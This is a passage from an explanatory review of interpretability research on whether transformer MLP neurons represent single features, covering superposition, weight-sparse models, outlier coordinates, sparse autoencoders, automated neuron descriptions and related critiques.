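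On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a form of normalisation, after the activation function brought the performance of models of up to 50 billion parameters roughly level with that of ordinary models of the same size.

Three of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 text snippets on which it was strongly active and spent one to two minutes looking for a single rule that covered at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. For each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the altered one. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they judged about 35 per cent of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the altered ones. At 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent, or roughly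 20 and 25 neurons, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Part of the gain came from the extra LayerNorm, since a 16-layer model with it but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two. The scores also depended on how strictly the raters judged. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, accepted only about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons.

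Elhage and colleagues warned that LayerNorm might be restoring superposition. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes the whole vector small, but LayerNorm enlarges it again before the down-projection. To check this, one of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. He knew which examples were which, so this check was weaker than the blinded ratings.

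They took the loss and recovery of performance as moderate evidence that models benefit from superposition. They later became more pessimistic about the rating method, because a neuron's strongest activations are weak evidence of whether it is monosemantic across its full range, especially in a model designed to make strong activations clean. The toy neuron with a large weight for A and a small one for B illustrates the problem. The study shows that architecture can change how many neurons look interpretable at a glance, but it does not show that 60 per cent of the neurons each carried only one feature.

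### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations at several points in the network. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

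To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the model at its average activation. Among models that performed equally well on ordinary text, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models, which have no limit on how many weights can be nonzero.

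The circuit for closing strings uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. Some of its parts kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

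Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they do not expect the method to reach the strongest models. For a fixed total size, removing more weights made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

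Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on most comparisons, but Drori found that the search could produce circuits that the model did not really use. One test used a nonsensical task in which the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95 per cent accurate, compared with about 10 units for choosing the right pronoun. Removing the rest of the model also changed the meaning of some units. For example, one unit responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

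Drori set the unused units to zero instead of to their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but he acknowledges that they may be less faithful. He blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. His results still make the sixteenfold reduction hard to interpret until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter search.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They deleted one nonzero MLP weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. The rule could cover no more than half of the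 text and had to work on new samples.

About 15 per cent of the weights passed in a model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6 per cent passed in a sparse model from Drori. The figure was 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have had a meaning that no such rule could express.

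However, a single neuron can depend on many weights. One neuron that seemed simply to detect digits had nine nonzero input weights, and different weights mattered for numbers of one, two and three digits. In a dense model, a neuron could represent a single feature by combining thousands of small weights that are not meaningful individually. The low figures for dense models are therefore not evidence against aligned neurons.

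### From special designs to ordinary models

These experiments show that training can produce aligned neurons, and that sparsity and architecture affect how many. This doesn't imply that ordinary large models have them, because the changes that encourage alignment also change the MLP's task. In a weight-sparse transformer, for example, rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros in the surrounding weight matrices. The stream's own axes are therefore privileged, and many features already lie along them, so an MLP layer in such a model has much less to unpack than one in Llama.

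Forcing features to align with neurons has made models perform worse, which is another reason to doubt that standard transformers align them on their own. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalising the hidden activations, but the error went up. SoLU without LayerNorm and the weight-sparse models were also less capable for their size or compute. If aligned features were already the best solution for a standard transformer, forcing them should barely reduce performance. But the constraints may also remove useful computation unrelated to superposition, so the drop in performance does not measure how much superposition an ordinary model has.

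Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their MLP neurons into groups and run only a few groups for each token. They reasoned that such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so fewer features would have to share neurons.

Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to link sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model together with translations, called bridges, between its residual stream and that of an existing dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the coordinate that represented the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model's stream. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model's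 stream therefore appears to contain a direction for the type of quotation mark, but the experiment did not test whether any of the dense model's MLP neurons represents that feature.

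## Measurements of the residual stream

In ordinary language models, researchers have to infer from the residual stream's vectors how it stores features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes the compression claim as an equation, which in the notation used above is

r = Wf + ε

The columns of W are the feature directions, which outnumber the coordinates of r. The vector f holds the features' strengths, nearly all of which are zero, and ε is noise. The equation does not assign a meaning to any single coordinate of r. In trained models the coordinates are not arbitrary, even though rotating the stream need not change a model's predictions.

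### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times as large as those in other coordinates. In 2023, Anthropic investigated this in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. It counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one outlier over about 131,000 tokens of text.

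To avoid relying on a threshold, Anthropic also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token, this is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If every feature had a random direction, the coordinates of r would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Anthropic randomly rotated the same vectors.

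A few coordinates can dominate the kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the last one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. High kurtosis therefore shows that the axes are special in some way, but not that a typical coordinate carries its own feature.

Anthropic then tested several possible causes. LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes because it subtracts the coordinates' mean and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. A model trained without either operation performed just as well, and its tails were at least as heavy.

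Floating-point precision was another possible cause. Computers lose accuracy when they add large and small numbers, so it might help a model to keep large and small features on separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model changed its loss by less than the usual difference between training runs. Anthropic also trained two models that rotated the vector whenever a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. One used the same rotation throughout, and the other a different one each time. Both predicted text as well as the original model, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3.

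In the model with a single rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers use for computation, but they almost vanished in the model with many rotations. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weight matrices and become large only if many layers share those axes.

This left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the weight. Suppose the gradients for two weights are 10 and 0.1. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, say 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, let Adam take its step and rotate back, the weights move by about 1.41 and 0 instead. How the weights change during training with Adam therefore depends on the choice of axes. Anthropic attributed the effect to Adam only tentatively, since another mechanism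 could still be involved.

### Later evidence about Adam

*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared a model trained with Adam to one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes the same step whichever axes are used. The model trained with SGD had no privileged basis. In the discussion, Caples explained that SGD has no bias against features that lie along the axes, but that a model is very unlikely to start out with such features by chance. Caples also guessed that a privileged basis created by Adam would survive a later switch to SGD.

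*From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients into a different basis before computing their running averages. This greatly reduced the kurtosis of the residual stream and nearly eliminated the outliers. After reviewing several such experiments, *S2D* (2026) concluded that the outliers' extreme size is mostly a by-product of optimisation, although the directions they lie in carry meaning.

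The size of the outliers probably depends on the task or the data as well as the optimiser. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), kurtosis was far lower in image classifiers than in language models of similar size, even when the classifiers had largely the same transformer architecture.

### A dense component

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues tested the assumption that nearly all the entries of f are zero. They proposed that the stream also has a dense component, which occupies only a few directions but is active on most tokens.

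One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and added a small linear path beside each one. The path compresses the stream's vector into 24 numbers and expands it again, without requiring any of the 24 to be zero. The SAE reconstructs only the rest. This reduced the number of SAE units active on a large share of tokens by up to 84 per cent.

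The component largely coincides with the outlier coordinates and with the top principal components, the directions along which the activation vectors vary most. Removing it multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same directions, multiplied the loss by only 2.8. Small differences in what one removes evidently change the loss a lot, so the exact figures may not carry over to other layers or models.

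A 7.5-fold rise in loss is also more than missing information alone would explain. If the intact model had a loss of 2.5, for example, the damaged one would have a loss of about 19, while guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give only 12.5, so the damaged model would be confidently wrong. One possible reason is that normalisation scales up everything else once the largest part of the vector is gone. A topic classification test gives better evidence of what the component contains. With the component removed, accuracy on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark fell from 98.7 per cent to chance.

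This is consistent with the experiments with OrthoAdam, because a model that has developed outliers can depend on them even though training can produce a good model without them.

A dense component does not fit a purely sparse sum, because superposition relies on sparsity. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues likewise gave features that were always present directions of their own. A better equation for the stream might be

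r = Bz + Wf + ε

where B has 24 columns and the entries of z are rarely zero. In Gemma 2 2B, that leaves 2,280 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions for the sparse features, so the stream can still be heavily compressed.

The dense component makes it harder for an MLP neuron to detect a feature. By the earlier noise calculation, if a neuron reads along a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, a component 48 times as strong as a feature would typically produce a false reading as large as the feature. The neuron can cancel this reading with its constant term if the reading is constant. If it varies between tokens, the neuron has to read almost at right angles to the component to avoid it.

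### Bag of Dims

In *Bag of Dims* (2026), Nalagatla of Amazon Web Services claimed that the sign of each residual stream coordinate carries content and its size carries confidence, so one can read concepts from the stream without training a dictionary.

The method passes every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and records the sign of each coordinate. For a category such as animals, it compares 50 example tokens with the whole vocabulary. A coordinate that is positive for 90 per cent of the animal words and 30 per cent of all words scores 0.8, where 0.5 means no difference. In four language models, the best single coordinate for each category scored 0.77 to 0.84 on average across 175 categories. Ranking words by the number of sign agreements over many coordinates placed a word from the category above another word about 98 per cent of the time. Replacing every number in the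 final vector with its sign preserved 60 to 93 per cent of top-five accuracy in predicting the next token.

In Nalagatla's controls, random groups of 50 words scored lower than real categories. Untrained versions of two models had no detectable categories, and an untrained version of a third had 11. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced prediction accuracy to zero. These controls show that the patterns come from training and track real categories, but they don't test whether the axes are special. Testing that would require rotating the stream at random and repeating the measurements.

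Signs may well work in other bases too. If a vector's coordinates are normally distributed, the cosine similarity between the vector and its list of signs is about 0.80, whichever axes one uses. A category that shifts the whole vector will also shift thousands of coordinates in a rotated basis, and some of these may separate the category well from others.

Nalagatla also flipped the signs of a category's coordinates while the model was running. This lowered the scores the model gave to words from that category, but only when more than roughly 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped. A pattern over hundreds of coordinates is much like an ordinary direction in the stream, as expected under the compression claim. The models that Anthropic trained with rotations predicted text just as well without special coordinates in the stream, so ordinary models do not need a code based on single coordinates,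 even if they use one.

Another argument was that the signs of different coordinates are almost independent in language models but not in small toy models with superposition. A revised version, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), weakens this argument with a toy model of 46 features in 20 dimensions. Its signs were about as independent as a language model's, although its features clearly shared dimensions. The researchers state that they do not refute superposition. They also found 37,000 to 682,000 concepts per catalogue, far more than the stream has dimensions. These concepts are groups of tokens, and their number depends on a threshold for merging similar groups, so it is not a count of the features a model uses.

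### Do neurons write along the sign patterns?

The first version of the paper also linked the patterns to MLP neurons. Nalagatla compared 1,500 patterns with the signs of each neuron's writing direction. In Qwen 3.5 4B, 88 patterns had a neuron that matched more than 70 per cent of their signs. Gemma 3 4B had 27 such patterns and Mistral 7B had three. Random and shuffled weights produced none, so a few neurons match patterns far better than chance. A looser count, which ignored small weights, raised the share of matched patterns in Qwen from 6 to 20 per cent.

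For the remaining patterns, Nalagatla tested groups of neurons. In Qwen, a majority vote among the 200 best-matching neurons reproduced 79 per cent of a typical pattern's signs. Nalagatla reported no random control for this result, and selection alone could produce it, so it is no evidence that neurons write the patterns together. If the signs of all 9,216 neurons were random, the 200 that best matched a pattern of 897 coordinates would each match about 54 per cent of its signs. Their majority vote would match about 87 per cent, which is more than the trained neurons achieved.

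Both versions are preprints, and the second makes a narrower claim about neurons. Nalagatla and colleagues found that the signs of neuron activations also track categories, but they did not establish that those neurons write the concepts into the stream. In Qwen, the best neuron scored 0.82 on average and the best stream coordinate 0.80, although there were 3.6 times as many neurons as coordinates to choose from. The comparison used the stream after the layer instead of the layer's input, so it is not a good test of whether the MLP separates features.

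The revision also reduced the method's advantage over SAEs. In the first version, sign patterns scored 0.952 at recognising categories and the best single SAE unit scored 0.824. In the revised set-up, which tested both on words not used for selection, sign patterns scored 0.990 and the best single SAE unit scored 0.971.

### What sparse autoencoders show about compression

SAEs provide the most familiar evidence that the stream is compressed, since they can rebuild its vectors from a few directions out of a dictionary much larger than the stream. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each SAE computes

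f = σ(Er + b)

r′ = Vf + c

where the columns of V are the dictionary's directions, E is a matrix that reads the stream, and b and c hold constant terms. The researchers choose the number of directions before training, and they design the network so that most entries of f are zero. Neither number is therefore a discovery about the model. For Gemma 3 4B, whose stream has 2,560 dimensions, Nalagatla and colleagues used released dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 units. That is 6 or 102 units per dimension for the same model.

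Good reconstruction shows that a few dictionary directions can approximate each vector, but this can also be true when the underlying structure is simpler. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE could give each of twelve units a two-hour sector of the circle. It would seem to have found twelve features in two dimensions, even if the model used only the angle. *Gemma Scope* calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from features the model itself may have.

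Units with clear descriptions are not conclusive evidence of compression either. Nalagatla cites an experiment in which SAEs found interpretable units in untrained transformers. Deng and colleagues found that removing 2,048 SAE units related to topics barely affected topic classification, while removing the dense component reduced it to chance. A unit can therefore track a property without being essential to how the model represents it. The evidence for compression would be stronger if researchers found more directions than the stream has dimensions, and removing those directions had distinct and predictable effects on the model.

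### What remains of the compression claim

The simplest argument that the residual stream compresses features comes from the vocabulary. Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 tokens, each with its own embedding, but its residual stream has only 2,560 dimensions. The model uses the identity of the current token, so if each identity counts as a feature, the stream must hold more features than it has dimensions, and their directions must overlap.

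But this is the easiest kind of superposition, because each position has only one current token. The embeddings of related words could also be combinations of a smaller set of features. The hypothesis requires a stronger form of compression, in which many features share the stream on the same token, so that an MLP layer has features to separate.

The evidence is compatible with this, allowing for a small dense component and for axes that the Adam optimizer has made special. But we can't tell from the kurtosis measurements or the SAEs how many features are present at once, which largely determines how much interference a single neuron has to filter out.

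## What individual neurons respond to and write

To find out how well single neurons handle this interference, researchers have studied what the neurons respond to. Many collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and describe what those passages have in common. Others start from labelled concepts, such as plural nouns, or examine only the neuron's weights.

### Writing and scoring descriptions

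Llama 3.1 8B has too many neurons to describe by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a procedure that later work builds on:

1. One model, the explainer, sees excerpts on which the neuron is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "phrases about deadlines".
2. Another model, the simulator, sees the description and some excerpts without their activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
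3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones.

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. The descriptions scored only 0.151 on average. Those for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons not very interesting.

A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic. The neuron could represent a single concept that humans have no word for, or GPT-4 could have missed the pattern, since human descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's.

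Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. According to Bau Lab's class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, they started from random directions, described each one, adjusted it to raise its score and repeated the process. The final directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This seems to favour the view that features are patterns across many neurons, but the comparison is uneven because the directions were optimised for that score and the neurons were not. Testing whether neurons are special would require comparing them with unoptimised random directions.

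Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the procedure and applied it to every MLP neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained for the task wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and they kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron in the last layer, a candidate about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one about word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The project cost about 5 cents per neuron.

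Because Llama's neurons are gated, Choi and colleagues described strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. One neuron was strongly positive on excerpts mentioning the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and strongly negative on excerpts about Portland and Puget Sound. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a gated neuron can serve one feature with its positive activations and another with its negative ones.

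On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, but the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones. With a larger Llama model as the simulator, which had no such training, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34. The score is a correlation, so its square is the share of variance that the predictions can account for. For the automatic descriptions, that share is 37 per cent with the first simulator and 14 per cent with the second. The score therefore depends heavily on the simulator, and the gap between GPT-2 XL and Llama does not show that Llama has cleaner neurons.

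Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 held-out excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, plus five random ones. A description can therefore score well without covering the neuron's weaker activations. They acknowledge that some of the model behaviours they wanted to explain depended on these weaker activations. They also found "Bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

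### What the descriptions miss

A description can also score highly despite being wrong about strong activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still score well if the test excerpts contain few uses of "stop" in other contexts.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions for such errors. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted the description, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description.

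On average, the neurons were active in 64 per cent of the cases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. For example, GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". It was also active on a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

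Huang and colleagues show how such a description could earn a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five excerpts with strong activations and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The score will therefore almost never reflect the mistake, even though half of the description is wrong.

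Their test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring descriptions covered most of a neuron's strongest activations, so some of the activations they missed may be weak. Weak activations on unrelated text would not matter much if they had little effect on later layers, but the test cannot measure that effect.

Huang and colleagues also tried combining neurons. A threshold on a single neuron, fitted to the data, gave an F1 score of 0.60, where F1 combines the two error rates and 1 means no errors. A weighted sum of 16 neurons with similar descriptions scored 0.73, and 16 random neurons scored 0.69. If half of the test cases fitted the description, answering yes every time would score 0.67, so the 16-neuron results are only weak evidence about whether the concepts are spread over several neurons.

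Finally, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions imply. For a neuron described as responding to years, one can run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the activation it has for a different year. If the model relies on that neuron alone for the year, its answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had this kind of influence. That counts against strict alignment, under which changing one neuron should change how the model uses its feature. The neurons may still carry information about the concept, because other neurons could carry it as well and keep the answer the same.

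### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single short description of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has to be vague or incomplete. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each neuron several descriptions. A language model first writes a broad description that includes every plausible pattern in the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. The model then breaks this description into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups those with similar meanings. The model revises a description for each group over about five rounds, using the activation scores as feedback.

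The researchers examined four layers in each of three models:

| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

The gain of 0.05 to 0.10 comes from revising the descriptions, since the number of concepts stays the same. It is therefore not evidence that splitting a neuron's behaviour into several concepts explains it better.

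The number of concepts also depends on the method. The explainer has instructions to list every plausible pattern, and the count depends on which of these the clustering algorithm groups together. A neuron that responds only to French might get separate descriptions for French names and French menus. Running the procedure on artificial neurons with a single known feature could measure this overcounting. The count may also be too low, because the method uses only strong activations and weaker ones may involve further concepts.

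In Llama, layer 10 had the highest count and the lowest score. Choi and colleagues similarly found that average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. Neurons about a third of the way through this model therefore seem to be the hardest to describe, though the two studies used similar text and methods.

Researchers can now examine many more neurons without running the models themselves. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, started in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. In November 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85 per cent of the neurons would have none. These figures also don't measure how accurate the explanations are.

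### Searching for chosen concepts

Descriptions of neurons depend on a person or a model recognising a pattern. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a concept first, labelling text for it and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from a model's activations. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons. If a probe with one neuron does nearly as well as a probe with many, that neuron is a good candidate for an aligned feature.

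Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing in 2023. Gerstner and Schütze summarise their position as a middle one in this debate, in which interpretable features correspond to small combinations of neurons, or sometimes to a single neuron. As with other readouts, a successful probe does not show that the model uses the concept.

In his MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) asked whether the neurons' directions track concepts better than other directions do. He labelled tokens from the Brown corpus of English texts for 12 linguistic concepts. For each concept, he sampled 5,000 tokens with it and 5,000 without it. He then measured the residual stream of a GPT-2 model along every direction in six sets, and recorded how accurately the best direction in each set classified the tokens using a single threshold.

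The table shows some of the accuracies for the residual stream after attention in layer 6, where that layer's MLP reads it. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Concept | Neurons' reading directions | Neurons' writing directions | Stream coordinates | Main directions of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | 89% | 79% | 63% | 63% |
| Plural noun | 91% | 91% | 72% | 68% |
| Adjective | 85% | 80% | 72% | 67% |
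| Inside a noun phrase | 85% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Root word of the sentence | 65% | 62% | 57% | 56% |

The reading directions did best on most concepts and in most layers. Kearney concluded that the MLP's first layer, the up-projection, is the most representative basis for these concepts.

But part of this lead may come simply from having more neurons to choose from. A GPT-2 layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so the neurons have four times as many chances to produce a good match. The comparison with the writing directions is fairer, because there are as many writing directions as reading directions. The reading directions are clearly ahead for noun phrases but tied for plural nouns. An equal number of random directions would have been a useful control.

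The thesis also cannot show that the MLP separates features, because Kearney measured the stream before the nonlinearity. A probe that could use any weighted sum of the stream's coordinates would do at least about as well as the best neuron. The important question for alignment is how much better it would do, and Kearney's results don't answer it because they compare only fixed sets of directions. They do show that some neurons read along directions that track grammatical concepts fairly well, though an accuracy of 85 per cent still leaves many errors.

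### How reading and writing directions relate

Kearney also found many neurons in GPT-2 and GPT-J, a larger open model, that write in nearly the same direction they read or nearly the opposite one. He called the first kind "preserve" neurons and the second "erase" neurons. In a few examples from an early layer of GPT-2, removing one erase neuron left much more of the original signal in the direction that neuron reads. This supports the earlier suggestion by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues that some neurons clear space in the residual stream.

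Gerstner and Schütze extended the comparison to gated neurons in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted neurons by the cosine similarity of each of the two reading directions with the writing direction, and treated values between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly perpendicular. To illustrate the main classes, suppose that the stream contains a direction for "the next word is *review*":

- An enrichment neuron reads this direction with both rows and writes more of it.
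- A depletion neuron reads it and writes its reverse.
- A conditional enrichment or depletion neuron does the same only if its gate detects something else, such as that a verb should come next.
- A proportional change neuron detects "review" with its gate and writes more or less of it, depending on the other reading.
- An orthogonal output neuron writes something different from what it reads.

In all 12 models, the typical similarity between the up-projection row and the writing direction was positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers. Enrichment neurons dominated the early and middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add detail to the model's representation of a concept, as an early step in recalling facts about it.

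Chance cannot explain similarities above 0.5, since two random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.016. But 0.5 is a loose standard. At that similarity, the angle between the reading and writing directions is 60 degrees, and only a quarter of the writing direction's squared length lies along the reading direction. A neuron that responds to Ireland and writes information about Dublin might therefore count as an enrichment neuron, even though it adds a new fact.

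Enrichment neurons can align with individual features, but they don't have to. A neuron that reads and writes an equal mixture of French and recipes would also be an enrichment neuron. The classification describes how the neuron changes that mixture but does not establish whether the mixture is one feature or two.

### Splitting one neuron's weights

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tried to separate such mixtures. Their method, ROTATE, needs only the model's weights, not text. It uses the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's writing direction by this matrix shows which tokens the neuron most promotes or suppresses.

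These scores have high kurtosis if a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues expected neurons with a single concept to show this pattern, and checked neurons that an earlier study had linked to single concepts in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. Their median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and at the 95th in OLMo. Some neurons therefore seem to write a single concept, but the high percentiles suggest that they are unusual.

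For other neurons, ROTATE looks for simpler directions close to the original weight vector w. It searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where z holds the token scores of v. The first term favours vectors that affect few tokens, the rest keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance. After finding one direction, the method hides the tokens that stood out most and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels.

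They applied ROTATE to the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 random neurons from each of two layers per model. They split the gate rows to study what the neurons respond to and the writing directions to study what the neurons promote. To test a channel of a gate row, they had a language model describe it and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fit.

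Between 46 and 71 per cent of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17 to 25 per cent in a random baseline. Channels also did better than directions from sparse autoencoders. The test is not very demanding, because the random baseline is well above the 5 per cent that the significance threshold would allow if the two sets of texts did not differ systematically.

The channels alone don't show that a neuron has several features, because any vector is the sum of many others. The stronger evidence comes from removing one channel from the weights. Suppose that a neuron's gate row is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, v₁ and v₂. There are two possibilities:

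- **Two features.** French text contains v₁ and recipes contain v₂. The reading is 1 in either case, so the neuron's gate cannot distinguish them. If we remove v₁ from the row, the reading drops to 0 on French text and stays at 1 on recipes.
- **One feature.** French text always contains both vectors, so the reading is 2. If we remove v₁, the reading drops to 1 on all French text.

Avrahamy and colleagues found that removing a channel suppressed a neuron's response to texts matching that channel but preserved its response to others. A neuron that responds to two features would behave this way, so the result counts against the idea that each neuron carries only one. Removing channels from the writing directions likewise stopped neurons from promoting particular concepts.

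The channels could still be parts of a broader concept. If one channel covered French towns and another French food, removing either would have a selective effect, even though "things to do with France" would describe the whole neuron well. We also can't infer the number of features from the number of channels, because the researchers chose to run 50 searches. ROTATE looks for directions that stand out in the vocabulary, so it may miss features that no small set of tokens expresses, such as the position of a word in a sentence. The researchers chose layers whose weights they expected to align well with the vocabulary, so the results may be less clear in other layers.

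Avrahamy and colleagues also merged the descriptions of each neuron's channels into one and compared it with a description made by the method of Choi and colleagues. The merged descriptions won two to three times as often as Choi and colleagues' descriptions. Descriptions written from a neuron's strongest activations therefore seem to leave out much of what the neuron responds to, even when they score well on those activations.

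## Whether intervals of activation track concepts

A neuron that responds to several concepts might still be readable if each concept had its own range of activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 1 on recipes and about 4 on French text. An observer could then infer from an activation of 3.9 that the text is French. The neuron would need two descriptions, one for each range, but separating the concepts would not require training a dictionary.

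### Fitting an interval to each concept

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such ranges in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and in three older models, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. The concepts were mostly labels from standard text datasets. AG-News, for example, sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Other datasets have labels for six emotions, 14 types of encyclopedia article, or whether a film review is positive.

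For each text, they recorded one vector. In GPT-2 and Llama, it comes from the position where the model is about to predict the label. They then took all the training texts with a given label and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate. The concept's interval on that coordinate is

μ ± 2.5σ

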